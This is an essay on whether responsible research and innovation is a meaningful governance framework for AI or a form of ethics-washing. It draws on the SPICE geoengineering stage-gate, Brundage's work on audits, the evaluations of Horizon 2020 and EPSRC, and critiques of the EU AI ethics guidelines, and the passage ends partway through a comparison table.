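# Is responsible research and innovation a meaningful framework for AI, or ethics-washing?

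## What does responsible research and innovation ask for, and how was it applied to AI?

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach to governing new technology that the European Commission has promoted since 2011. Its advocates want researchers, funders and companies to think about the consequences of their work while they are doing it, question their aims, involve the public, and change course when what they learn calls for it. British and academic writers often use "responsible innovation" to mean nearly the same thing.

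People disagree about whether RRI has anything to offer artificial intelligence. Supporters think it does, because the field moves fast, affects almost everyone and has weak habits of self-examination. Critics suspect ethics-washing, in which the language of responsibility helps developers look careful while avoiding real constraints, especially legal ones. Two other terms that use the word "responsible" confuse the debate. "Responsible AI" is the label that companies, consultancies and academics put on work to make AI systems fair, transparent, accountable and safe. A "responsible scaling policy" is a set of written rules in which an AI developer ties the safeguards it promises to the dangerous capabilities of its models. These policies are separate from RRI, so a company's failure to follow its own policy is not evidence for or against RRI.

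### The problem of timing

RRI responds to a problem that is older than its name, the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know which changes they will want. By the time the harm is plain, firms have invested, users have formed habits, and change has become slow and expensive. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the effects cars would have on cities, and by the time anybody could, planners had rebuilt the cities around cars.

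RRI's advocates mostly assume that a good deal of ignorance will remain despite efforts to predict better, so they focus on keeping projects easy to change and getting more kinds of people to look at them early.

René von Schomberg, a European Commission official, did much to bring responsible research and innovation into European policy. An interviewee quoted in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019) recalled that von Schomberg thought research ethics had turned inward by the late 2000s. It dealt with fabricated data and plagiarism, which are matters between scientists, and had little to do with the rest of society. *What's next for responsible artificial intelligence* (Herrmann, 2023) treats his 2011 definition as the standard one in policy. The definition describes a transparent process in which innovators and other members of society become "mutually responsive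 to each other" and consider whether the innovation and its marketable products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

Von Schomberg proposed judging whether an innovation is desirable by the aims of the European Union's treaties, which include sustainable development, equality between women and men, and a high level of environmental protection. Member states have already ratified those aims, so in his view nobody has to invent an ethics for each new technology.

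The other influential definition, from *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013), has no such anchor. It defines responsible innovation as looking after the future, starting now, through "collective stewardship of science and innovation". It specifies how people should deliberate but leaves open what they should conclude.

The two accounts support different objections to the same product. Suppose a company builds software that reads pupils' emotions in class. On von Schomberg's account, an objector can point to a treaty value, such as human dignity, and argue that the product is wrong however carefully the company developed it. On the 2013 account, the objector has to show that the company failed to think ahead, left the pupils out of the process or ignored what it heard. But the treaty's values conflict with each other (the Union also commits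 itself to a highly competitive economy), and they carry no authority with a developer in California or Shenzhen. The 2013 account is easier to apply outside the Union, but a determined company could complete every step and still build the product it first planned. Brundage used the 2013 account to assess AI for pragmatic reasons, because scholars cited it heavily and no rival list had won wide agreement.

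### Four dimensions

Stilgoe and colleagues divide responsible innovation into anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Funders later turned these into shorter working lists that are less demanding than the original four.

Anticipation means describing several plausible futures for a technology, both social and technical, and using them to make better choices now. The aim is to prepare for any of several outcomes rather than to predict the right one. Typical methods are scenario workshops and technology assessment. Before training a text-writing model, for example, a team would meet people who understand fraud, schools and political propaganda, work out how the model might be used in each area, and decide which early signs of trouble to watch for.

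Brundage found little of this in AI as of 2019. The developers behind "deepfakes", videos that put a chosen person's face on someone else's body, had not discussed that use in advance, though he thought more effort might have revealed it. Even an expert exercise he helped run on malicious uses of AI flagged fake media only as a general danger and missed face-swapped pornography, which appeared while the group was writing its report.

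Reflexivity is the habit of examining one's own assumptions by asking why this problem was chosen, who benefits from this definition of success, and what everyone in the organisation takes for granted. Some laboratories have hosted social scientists who put such questions to researchers during their daily work. An AI team might start by asking whether its benchmarks measure anything its users need. It might also check whether its members agree with one another. Brundage cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers tended to believe, wrongly, that their peers shared their views on how soon various advances would come.

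Inclusion means bringing in people beyond the usual experts, early enough to influence decisions. Methods include citizens' juries and lay members on expert committees. For a hiring tool, job applicants and recruiters would help decide what the software scores before anyone writes it. Brundage compares two American exercises to show the range of quality. For its sessions on asteroids, NASA gathered a representative sample of lay people, with background material and active facilitators. The organisers passed on experts' answers as anonymous text so that an expert's status would not sway participants, and NASA had a real decision to make among several options. The 2016 White House workshops on AI, two of which Brundage attended, were mostly lectures followed by questions.

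Responsiveness is the capacity to change what one is doing because of the other three, which without it are just conversation. An AI team would need to decide in advance which findings would delay or stop a release, set aside time and money for redesign, and give somebody the authority to say no. Brundage criticized the field most harshly on this point, arguing that the principles AI researchers had signed were mostly too abstract to affect daily work and that people ignored the specific ones. For example, a group convened by a British research council wrote in 2011 that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Some years later Hanson Robotics was touring with "Sophia", a robot presented as having interests of its own, and Saudi Arabia gave it honorary citizenship. Brundage also describes a rhetorical trick in which proponents call a technology revolutionary when they want funding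 and ordinary when somebody raises the question of governing it.

Stilgoe and colleagues list regulation, standards and moratoriums among the tools of responsiveness, so a company that cites RRI as a reason to delay legislation misunderstands the framework. However, the framework doesn't make any of these tools compulsory. A developer that listens to the public and then ignores what it hears has failed at RRI, but RRI itself imposes no penalty for this.

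### The SPICE balloon

The framework grew partly out of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British project on whether spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. Most of it was desk and laboratory work. The contentious part was an outdoor trial, in which the team would fly a tethered balloon about a kilometre up and pump water through a hose. The water was harmless, but people were troubled that the trial was a rehearsal for spraying particles to cool the planet.

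The research councils paying for SPICE therefore imposed a stage-gate, a review that the project had to pass before the trial could go ahead. An independent panel judged the team on five criteria:

1. The trial was safe: the team had identified the main risks and could manage them.
2. The trial complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly enough to support a balanced discussion.
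4. The team had described future applications and impacts, and had ways of reviewing them as new information came in.
5. The team had ways of finding out what the public and other stakeholders thought of those applications and impacts.

In June 2011 the panel passed SPICE on the first two criteria and wanted more work on the other three. A conventional safety review would have covered roughly the first two, and the balloon flight would have gone ahead.

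The team then briefed the press about the trial, and in September the funders postponed it. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, who led the project, complained that the team had needed clearer signals that the funders would hold the trial back, and worried that the team would look as though it had gone ahead regardless. Meanwhile, almost all the participants in public discussion groups were willing to let the trial proceed, but very few were comfortable with ever using the technology, a finding that the first two criteria could not have produced.

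In May 2012 the team itself cancelled the trial. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, Watson's reasons were that no international rules existed for this kind of research and that a patent application on the hose system had created a possible conflict of interest. Most of the team had learned of the application only about a year into the project. SRM360 attributes the application to two members of the team, whereas Stilgoe and colleagues attribute it to a mentor at the funding workshop where SPICE began, with one of the project's investigators as co-applicant.

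RRI clearly deserves some credit for this. In a reaction published in 2012 by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, one scientist pointed out that SPICE never passed the gate, and that this alone was enough to postpone the trial. The delay also gave the team time to think about rules and ownership. But none of the five criteria dealt with intellectual property, and ordinary conflict-of-interest rules ought to catch a hidden patent interest. This is also a single case, described by people who took part in it.

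The framework's main defect was that it arrived after the research councils had already funded the project, even though the method is meant to act early. Macnaghten and Owen conceded in November 2011 that it should have been in place before the project was conceived, and that the test date should not have been announced until the team had met the criteria. The gate was effective because the councils controlled the money. An AI company that pays for its own research has no such body overseeing it unless somebody creates one.

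### Brundage: from RRI to audits

Miles Brundage brought RRI into AI more directly than anyone else. He was a doctoral student at Arizona State University, a centre of work on the subject. *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014) records a call with Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who sought Brundage out to learn how responsible innovation related to possible global catastrophes from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

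Brundage (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation*, objected that scholars examined the social effects of AI one application at a time, which gave little guidance to researchers working on anything else. He proposed three continuing habits for researchers. The first is to consider the social consequences of their design choices. A laboratory that sets out to assist workers will build something different from one that sets out to replace them, and it makes that choice long before it has a product. The second is to reflect on how they divide their time between theory and application, and on which applications they choose. The third is to talk with the public about what people want from AI and what they need to know.

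By 2019 Brundage thought this list was incomplete, and he added a fourth question, about how developers can prevent harmful uses and cooperate so that everyone publishes and deploys such systems responsibly. His reason was that AI is a general purpose technology, like electricity or writing. RRI scholars had started out studying fields like nanotechnology, where much of their work was to question inflated claims about how much the technology would change. Brundage instead assumed that AI would have a broad range of uses. If a system has thousands of possible uses, its makers cannot review them one by one, so the decision to publish it matters a great deal.

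GPT-2 was his example, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, smaller versions first, so as to learn about misuse before the largest version was out. When the largest version did come out, a public website had it running in less than an hour. That is the Collingridge dilemma on a very short clock. (Brundage took part in the release and discloses it, so this is not an outsider's assessment.)

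He also acknowledged shortcomings in RRI. Its prescriptions, including his own earlier ones, were very high-level and disconnected from day-to-day decisions. Its scholars had barely explored competition, which matters a great deal in AI because a laboratory that holds back on its own may see a rival publish the same thing. He saw a danger of capture too. Oil companies had been early users of scenario planning, and the benefits had gone to them. If only a small group took up anticipation in AI, it might help that group entrench its power.

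Brundage's dissertation has the imbalance he warned about. He tested three methods (scenario planning, expert surveys and workshops, and formal modelling), all of them for anticipation and reflexivity. He acknowledged that he had explored inclusion and responsiveness less, and those are the two dimensions that would require a developer to give something up.

Brundage was already working at OpenAI when he finished his dissertation, and he stayed there in policy research until October 2024. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes him as saying he learned there that companies were working out the norms by themselves. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its founding idea, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety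 audits* (2026), is that companies should no longer grade their own homework. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders rigorously check what the leading developers say about safety and security, and judge whether their models and the way they run the company meet the standards that apply. In an April 2026 *Scaling Laws* interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses in the new AI laws of California and New York, and the case for auditing the organisation as well as the model. A model can pass its tests while the company has poor security or ignores its own procedures.

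The two positions are connected, because the dissertation already called for accountability procedures to make sure that developers were not putting their capabilities to dangerous uses. The most serious failing he had found was that developers reflected and then did nothing different. Audits would help with this because someone outside the company would check. They would do less for the rest of RRI, because an auditor compares a developer with a standard and does not assess whether the public wanted the system or had any part in writing the standard.

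### Dignum and responsible AI

The second route into AI was through computer science. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, based *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on three principles. Accountability means that people affected by a system's decision can get an explanation and a justification of it. Responsibility means that someone in the chain of designers, manufacturers, owners and users has to answer for what the system does. Transparency means that outsiders can inspect how the system reaches its decisions and what data went into it.

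If a city used software to flag suspicious welfare claims, then under Dignum's principles a claimant could learn why the software flagged her, a particular official would answer for any mistakes, and an inspector could look at the records used to train the software.

Dignum discusses RRI in the book, and her approach shares a good deal with it. She wants developers to consult stakeholders, make their values explicit while they design, and treat responsibility as belonging to people, never to the machine. But her three principles apply to a system that someone has already chosen to build, so they don't cover the decision to build it. The city could satisfy all three without ever asking claimants whether they would have preferred more caseworkers, and the principles include nothing like the SPICE panel, which could hold up the whole project. They are much easier to use than RRI, though, because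 an engineer can find out whether a system gives reasons for its decisions far more easily than whether a team has been reflexive.

Later writers on responsible AI have drawn on RRI less than this shared ground might suggest. Herrmann searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 828 journal articles on responsible innovation and 2,489 on responsible AI. Only 147 referred to both, so about 94% of the responsible AI articles made no reference to responsible innovation. Some of them may use its ideas under other names, which a search of this kind would miss. Because the 147 articles are 18% of the first group and 6% of the second, Herrmann concludes that responsible innovation scholars refer to responsible AI three times as often as the reverse. But both percentages count the same articles, so the factor of three reflects only the relative sizes of the two fields.

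*Unravelling Responsible AI*, a 2025 review of reviews by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, describes responsible AI as RRI's principles focused on one technology. That is a reasonable account of how the two ideas fit together, but as a history of responsible AI it is hard to reconcile with Herrmann's count or with the paper's own evidence. Five of the 12 literature reviews it examined never explained what they meant by responsible AI.

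Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that responsible AI has no stable definition and does not specify who is responsible, for what, and to whom. They think RRI could help a good deal, particularly with bringing affected communities into the research. In the SPICE case, by contrast, a named team had to satisfy a named panel on five written points before it could fly a balloon.

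## What did it change in publicly funded research?

The European Commission adopted the term RRI before defining it. In May 2011 it brought academics and science-policy officials to Brussels for a two-day workshop. Few of them had heard the term, and the official who opened the meeting asked them to help define it. This account comes from *An unfinished journey?* by Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), who were all early advocates of RRI. They write that the Commission had mixed motives. Scandals over mad cow disease and genetically modified food had somewhat reduced public trust in science, and officials wanted citizens to accept new technologies because European competitiveness seemed to depend on them. Some officials also thought that the ethics studies the Commission had been funding were too weak for fields like AI, robotics and brain simulation.

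In 2012 Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, the EU's commissioner for research, proposed RRI as a theme for the whole of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020. A 2013 Commission paper set out four options for how much force RRI would have in the programme, from business as usual to a legally binding initiative. The Commission chose the second option, "improved business as usual".

### From four dimensions to a list of keys

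In practice, researchers encountered RRI as a list of topics called the RRI keys: public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. According to Owen and colleagues, the keys were headings from the Commission's existing programme on science and society, and keeping them gave the staff some continuity. Governance later dropped off the list because officials found it too hard to implement.

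The keys had advantages, since researchers recognised them and a university can count the women on its research teams or the articles that anyone can read for free. But they have little to do with the four dimensions. None of them involves working out how other people might use a team's results, or changing course if the answer is worrying. The SPICE team could have published openly, recruited more women, visited schools, held a public meeting and obtained ethics approval, and still have flown its balloon on schedule.

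The Commission's dedicated RRI programme, Science with and for Society, had a budget of EUR 462 million and had funded about 150 RRI projects by 2020. That is a lot for a field of this size, but it is about 0.6% of Horizon 2020's budget of nearly EUR 80 billion. Much of the money went to guides, training and networks for RRI itself, and researchers in other parts of Horizon 2020 often didn't know these existed.

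The Commission's own indicators looked fairly good. The first was the number of lasting changes that the dedicated programme brought about in research organisations, such as a new ethics committee. *A new Horizon for Society?* (Meier and Byland, 2020) reports around 400 of these by February 2020 against a target of 100, although the count still included one-off activities that would end with their funding. The second was the share of projects in which citizens, civil society groups or "other societal actors" helped shape the research. It was 11% across Horizon 2020, but only 0.3% among projects of the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic science. Officials classified each project while preparing its grant, so this share reflects what they expected projects to do, not what the teams later did.

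### What the evaluations found

In July 2020, Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues reported a much broader check in *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*. They read Horizon 2020's documents at every level, from policy statements to proposal evaluation forms, and interviewed 257 people across the programme's 19 subthemes. They also used text-mining software to search the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for 10 to 12 keywords per RRI key, to see how much of the policy had reached the research.

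RRI was present in the strategy papers, weaker in the calls for proposals and largely absent from the criteria reviewers used to judge applications. Its absence from the criteria matters most, because applicants write for the reviewers. If reviewers award no points for public engagement, a page about it just leaves less room for the science, as one person interviewed about the ERC complained.

The text-mining is the weakest part of the design, because a team may consult patients without using any of the chosen keywords, or use them all without consulting anyone. The study was also a snapshot of a programme that was still running. Neither problem affects the finding about the criteria, which anyone can confirm by reading the forms. Novitzky and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants, the vast majority of whom were not familiar with RRI.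 They caution that this doesn't make the researchers irresponsible. But a policy meant to run through the whole programme had not reached most of the people it was for.

*Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) looked for the reasons in 112 interviews across eight parts of the programme. Both studies came from the same EU-funded project, NewHoRRIzon, and seem to share interviews, so they don't independently confirm each other. Some obstacles were practical. The national advisers who help applicants often didn't know what RRI was, and the work programmes didn't point applicants to any dedicated resources for it. Elsewhere, secrecy and commercial interest got in the way. In security research, "citizens" turned out to mean practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives. In the industrial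 technologies line, which included computing, some interviewees feared that open access and ethical standards would put them at a disadvantage against competitors.

The most common obstacles were beliefs about what science is for. ERC interviewees saw RRI as a threat to a system that rewards only excellence, and some held that basic research does not have to account to society in this way. An interviewee in nuclear research said that a real technical problem had to be solved without the public. Others took offence at RRI. Tabarés and colleagues report that when one researcher tried to introduce it into a food project, co-workers saw this as an accusation that their earlier work had been careless.

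Food research was nevertheless the only one of the eight lines in which RRI reached the evaluation criteria. Its projects already worked with farmers, companies and other groups, and Tabarés and colleagues conclude that this habit explains the result more than the Commission's policy does. Even there, ethics usually meant consent forms, a privacy policy and a data management plan, and seldom included questions such as who should have rights over the genetic resources of modified plants. Applicants for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships had to fill in a table of ethical issues, but the people scoring the proposals were told not to look at it because a different board dealt with ethics.

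### Horizon Europe and the programme after it

By the time these results came out, the Commission had shifted its attention away from RRI. Von Schomberg had left the responsible department in 2012, and others soon left too. Carlos Moedas, who became research commissioner in the mid-2010s, preferred the language of "open science", and in 2019 the Commission merged its science and society unit into an open science unit. Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021–2027, has no separate line for RRI. Meier and Byland examined the draft legislation and found the term in one operational objective and one recital, an introductory paragraph with no binding force.

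Public involvement, one part of RRI, did better under the name "open science" than it had under RRI. Horizon Europe reviewers assess open science as part of a proposal's excellence, and that can include how the team will involve citizens and users. This shows that a European funder could include such involvement in its scoring. Since then, the pressure has been towards shorter forms. According to the European Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026), applicants in 2025 had to supply less information up front on several policy-related aspects. Most applicants will be glad of that, but it leaves fewer places to ask about the consequences of their research.

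The EU is now negotiating the programme for 2028–2034. The European Commission's July 2025 proposal lists principles to promote, including research ethics and integrity, gender equality and open science, but not RRI. Public engagement is still covered, because the proposal's definition of open science, as EU Monitor reproduces it, includes "involving citizens and end users in research and innovation". The member states' version, in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), strengthens the wording on gender and on bringing in the social sciences. Several of the keys therefore look likely to outlast RRI, the idea that once joined them. The European Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026. Its main demand, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026), is a budget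 of EUR 200 billion instead of the proposed EUR 175 billion.

### RRI alongside computing research

In computing, RRI was mostly an addition to other people's research. Owen and colleagues describe modest grants for responsible robotics, user engagement in the "internet of things" and RRI in computing generally, whose teams worked alongside the main technical consortia, and conclude that these efforts did not create a self-sustaining culture.

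Bringing the RRI team inside the project did not necessarily help. An interviewee in security research told Tabarés and colleagues that some projects set up a separate work package for responsible research, and wondered how much its members interacted with everyone else. The interviewee thought training and monitoring should run through the whole project. In the industrial technologies line, only a few projects treated the keys as more than a box-ticking exercise. A separate work package suits the technical partners, who can carry on as before while the proposal shows that somebody is dealing with responsibility. It also makes success hard to judge, because guides and workshops are easy to count, but changing the technology depends on people elsewhere in the project.

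### AREA in Britain

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the largest public funder of those subjects in Britain. In 2013 it adopted the four dimensions almost whole, under the label AREA (anticipate, reflect, engage, act), and it never used the keys. It expects every researcher it funds to anticipate the wider consequences of the work, reflect on them and engage with other people about them. Universities are supposed to help their staff learn how. EPSRC left the method to them, on the reasonable ground that a theoretical chemist and a robotics laboratory need different approaches.

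Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, searched 299 of EPSRC's funding calls from 2013 to 2017 and found responsible innovation in 58 of them, or 19%. Most of these calls mentioned it in a standard paragraph near the end that referred applicants to the framework without setting any further requirements. Only two calls linked it to how reviewers would judge proposals. Two of the paper's four authors had helped to design the framework, so they had no obvious reason to understate its influence.

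Between 2013 and 2016, no more than 1.2% of proposals in any year mentioned responsible innovation. Among standard grants, for which researchers choose their own topic, EPSRC received eight such proposals in about eight years and funded two. The funded projects that mentioned it were concentrated in quantum technology, doctoral training and synthetic biology, where the calls had strongly encouraged or required it. As in the Horizon 2020 study, keyword searches miss careful practice that goes by another name, but that can hardly explain a share this low.

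The doctoral centres are the most informative case. When EPSRC funded 115 of them in 2013/14, it encouraged them to teach responsible innovation. By the end of 2016, 91% reported some activity related to ethics, but only 3.5%, about four centres, reported training based on AREA. (They had just 100 words to answer, so a few may have left it out.) In its 2018 call, EPSRC made the training compulsory and told applicants to show that they had committed resources to it. It then funded 75 centres on those terms. The requirement at least ensures that students get some training, which encouragement mostly failed to do, but it may not change the research they go on to do.

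When Owen and colleagues interviewed EPSRC staff and academics, they heard much of what NewHoRRIzon's interviewers had heard on the continent. Researchers said that their work was too far from any application, or that its benefits were obvious. Promotion and national research assessments rewarded other things, so time spent on AREA could be a risk for a young academic. Interviewees also said that the government's overriding aim for publicly funded research was economic growth. A funder told to pursue growth has little reason to mark down a promising proposal because the applicants haven't thought hard enough about who might be worse off.

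Computing had more help with responsible innovation than most fields. In 2011 EPSRC funded a project on ethics in information technology, which its researchers then widened to responsible innovation. After 2013 the council also paid for an observatory, ORBIT, which offers online resources and training. Owen and colleagues name managers of the computing portfolio among the people who pushed the idea inside EPSRC. But by their calculation, quantum technology, doctoral training and synthetic biology accounted for 81% of the value of funded projects that mentioned responsible innovation. Digital economy projects shared the rest with healthcare, engineering and a few other themes. Advice and enthusiastic staff evidently had less effect than asking for responsible innovation in a funding call.

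### Diluted or refuted?

In *An unfinished journey?*, the founders of RRI defend it by arguing that its ambitious version was never tried. Owen and colleagues wanted to redirect innovation towards problems that society had chosen, and to challenge the assumption that innovation is good in itself. They argue that the Commission gave them a list of keys instead. They think the original aims are as necessary as before, and they count the community of researchers that grew up around RRI among its most lasting results.

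The Horizon 2020 results don't refute the original idea. If reviewers rarely scored RRI and most grant holders were unfamiliar with it, we can't learn from the programme what would have happened had they taken it seriously. Nor did any of these studies compare similar projects with and without RRI, which could have produced evidence against it.

In Britain, EPSRC had the founders' own framework and two of the founders at hand to advise, yet uptake was still tiny, so the keys can't be the main explanation for low uptake. Both funders announced a principle and then awarded nearly all of their money without regard to it.

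There is evidence that funders could do otherwise. EPSRC was one of the councils behind the SPICE stage-gate, and it later made doctoral training compulsory. The European Commission included open science in its scoring, and it proposes something like a stage-gate for 2028–2034. The European Innovation Council, which backs risky new technology, would support projects in stages and discontinue some of them. At each stage, expert programme managers would judge a project's potential to deliver "disruptive solutions". The Commission evidently considers it practical to stop a project halfway, but it has chosen other reasons for doing so.

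Scoring every proposal on RRI would probably not work either. Tabarés and colleagues recommend specific evaluation criteria but concede that these could encourage box-ticking, and the ethics table in the fellowship forms suggests what that would look like. A mathematician with a three-year grant has little to anticipate, and a reviewer with forty proposals to read can't tell sincere reflection from a well-written paragraph. RRI has a better chance in large, contentious programmes, where a funder can appoint a panel, ask specific questions and withhold the next payment. That is a much smaller role than its founders intended. A funder could fairly easily try it on a big public AI programme and check whether the review changed any projects.

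## Is the charge of ethics-washing justified?

People who allege ethics-washing usually have one of three complaints: that ethics replaces law, that RRI ignores power, or that public consultation gives developers legitimacy without giving the public anything. Each complaint needs different evidence. Most of the well-known evidence is about ethics replacing law, and it concerns AI ethics in general and hardly involves RRI.

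### Ethics in place of law

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) made an early version of this argument, calling ethics the new "industry self-regulation". It suited governments that could not or would not legislate, and companies that did not want to be regulated.

Wagner had watched a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly tell a conference how ethical the company was, while blaming the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. His other example was the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law and could simply be applied, whereas nobody can go to court over an ethical guideline. The Commission threatened stricter rules but didn't say when they would come, and Wagner concluded that companies would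 have to violate fundamental rights often and publicly before anyone could enforce them.

The logic is good, but the evidence is one remark on a panel and one announcement about guidelines that nobody had written yet. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the Commission's 52-member expert group that wrote them, and Klöver and Fanta report his account in *No red lines*. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, had to draft "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as in China, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines". The April 2019 guidelines contain neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and instead discuss tensions that developers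 should weigh and document.

By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobby associations and four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope as a main force behind the deletion. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment, so the story comes from the people who lost the argument. But anyone can check that the words are gone, and in slides for the European Parliament Metzinger (2019) was already complaining about it three weeks before publication. (The same slides record something that survived, an admission that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.)

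The dispute wasn't simply industry against ethics, though. One of the two people who drafted the red lines worked for a company. The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or independent of people, after two academics, Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. Metzinger himself, in an op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

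Rodrigo Ochigame went further and alleged that talk of "ethical AI" was part of a lobbying strategy. Ochigame worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and left in August 2019 over Ito's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) distinguishes three possibilities for any technology: no law, only voluntary principles; moderate law, requiring technical adjustments that don't much affect profits; and restrictive law, which curbs or bans the technology. The big companies accept the first two and oppose the third, and according to Ochigame the language of "ethical AI" let them do this respectably. While San Francisco and other cities were banning face recognition, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for milder rules such as tests for bias.

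Part of Ochigame's evidence is that a $27 million fund at MIT and Harvard paid for a good deal of early work on AI ethics, and that the fund's first director had led Google's public policy on AI. This shows that the industry had an opportunity to influence the field, but not that it did.

The emails are better evidence. In late 2018, the Partnership on AI, founded by Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, was preparing a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of software to score defendants' risk. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of such scores, but the Partnership's draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. Ito complained to a hedge fund manager that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab remained a member.

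Ochigame acknowledges facts that weaken the case. None of the big firms in the Partnership sold risk scores for bail, so they had little money at stake in this bill. Ito thought that Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's co-chair, had initially wanted something more substantive. The emails show how the question shifted from whether to use a technology to how to use it, but they don't show that anyone planned this.

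A binding EU law did follow the guidelines. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it entered into force in 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. If companies hoped that a debate about ethics would prevent legislation, they failed. Metzinger also accused them of trying to delay it, and here he has a point. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. But that delay lasted months, and the Act took six years. The Commission itself caused some of the remaining delay. After its White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

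The Act also revived some of the red lines. It bans social scoring, restricts live face recognition by the police and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, though it leaves out military systems. So Metzinger's list was not unrealistic, and dropping it from a voluntary document did less lasting damage than he feared. But the Act can't settle Ochigame's charge, which is that the companies wanted a law as long as it was moderate.

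### What ethics is for

The critics can overreach too. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) agrees that ethics-washing is growing but objects that many critics now treat ethics as if it consisted of company boards and codes. They dismiss moral philosophy as a public relations exercise, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower talk. For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into which policies are justified, including whether self-regulation is. This seems right. The red lines were applied ethics, and Wagner's complaint that a right without a court is no right is partly a moral one. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026) also warns that criticising AI can become a way of obscuring our own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

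None of this rescues a company that uses ethics as a cover. Floridi's contribution was to separate the different ways of misusing it:

- Ethics shopping is choosing, from the many codes on offer, the principles that fit what an organisation already does.
- Ethics bluewashing, his counterpart to greenwashing, is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to look more ethical.
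- Ethics lobbying is using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good and necessary legislation.
- Ethics dumping is doing research in a country with laxer rules and then importing the results.
- Ethics shirking is doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring less return.

Metzinger and Ochigame allege lobbying, while Wagner's account of DeepMind describes something closer to bluewashing. The lobbying charge does not fit RRI well, because RRI was funded mainly by public bodies with no product to protect, and the people who developed it count regulation among its tools. Horizon 2020 could be accused of bluewashing, a milder charge, because the Commission announced RRI for the whole programme and then mostly left it out of the scoring.

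Floridi also had a positive view of what voluntary ethics could do. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018), he defined soft ethics as what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with existing law. Hard ethics makes or changes the law. A company practises soft ethics when it pays its staff more than the legal minimum, but not when it cites that generosity as a reason to abolish the minimum.

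Soft ethics therefore needs decent law to build on. Floridi thought the EU had such law, but he named the United States as a place where hard ethics was needed to change the rules. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so his defence of voluntary ethics didn't cover them even in 2018. Three years later he had largely given up on self-regulation in Europe as well. In *The End of an Era*, Floridi (2021) credits the expert group with providing the ethical framework for the AI Act, but judges that self-regulation "did not work" and that law should replace it. He was not hostile to the industry, having sat on two of Google's advisory councils.

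### Wagner's test

Wagner also wanted to keep ethics. He proposed six minimum criteria for distinguishing "thick" approaches, which deserve to be taken seriously, from "thin" ones. The table shows how the SPICE stage-gate, RRI in Horizon 2020 and the EU guidelines rate against these criteria, though several of the ratings are debatable.

| Wagner's criterion | SPICE stage-gate | RRI in Horizon 2020 | EU ethics guidelines |
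|---|---|---|---|
| Early and regular participation by outsiders | Partly: public discussion groups, but only after funding | Rarely: planned in 11% of projects | Partly: open consultation, but industry had half the seats |
| Independent external oversight | Yes: a panel | Only for research ethics | No: companies check themselves |
| Transparent reasons for decisions | Mostly | No: reviewers seldom scored RRI | Partly: members had to reveal why the red lines went |
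| Stable, justified list of standards | Partly: five criteria, written for one trial | No: inherited headings, one later dropped | Mostly: principles based on fundamental rights |
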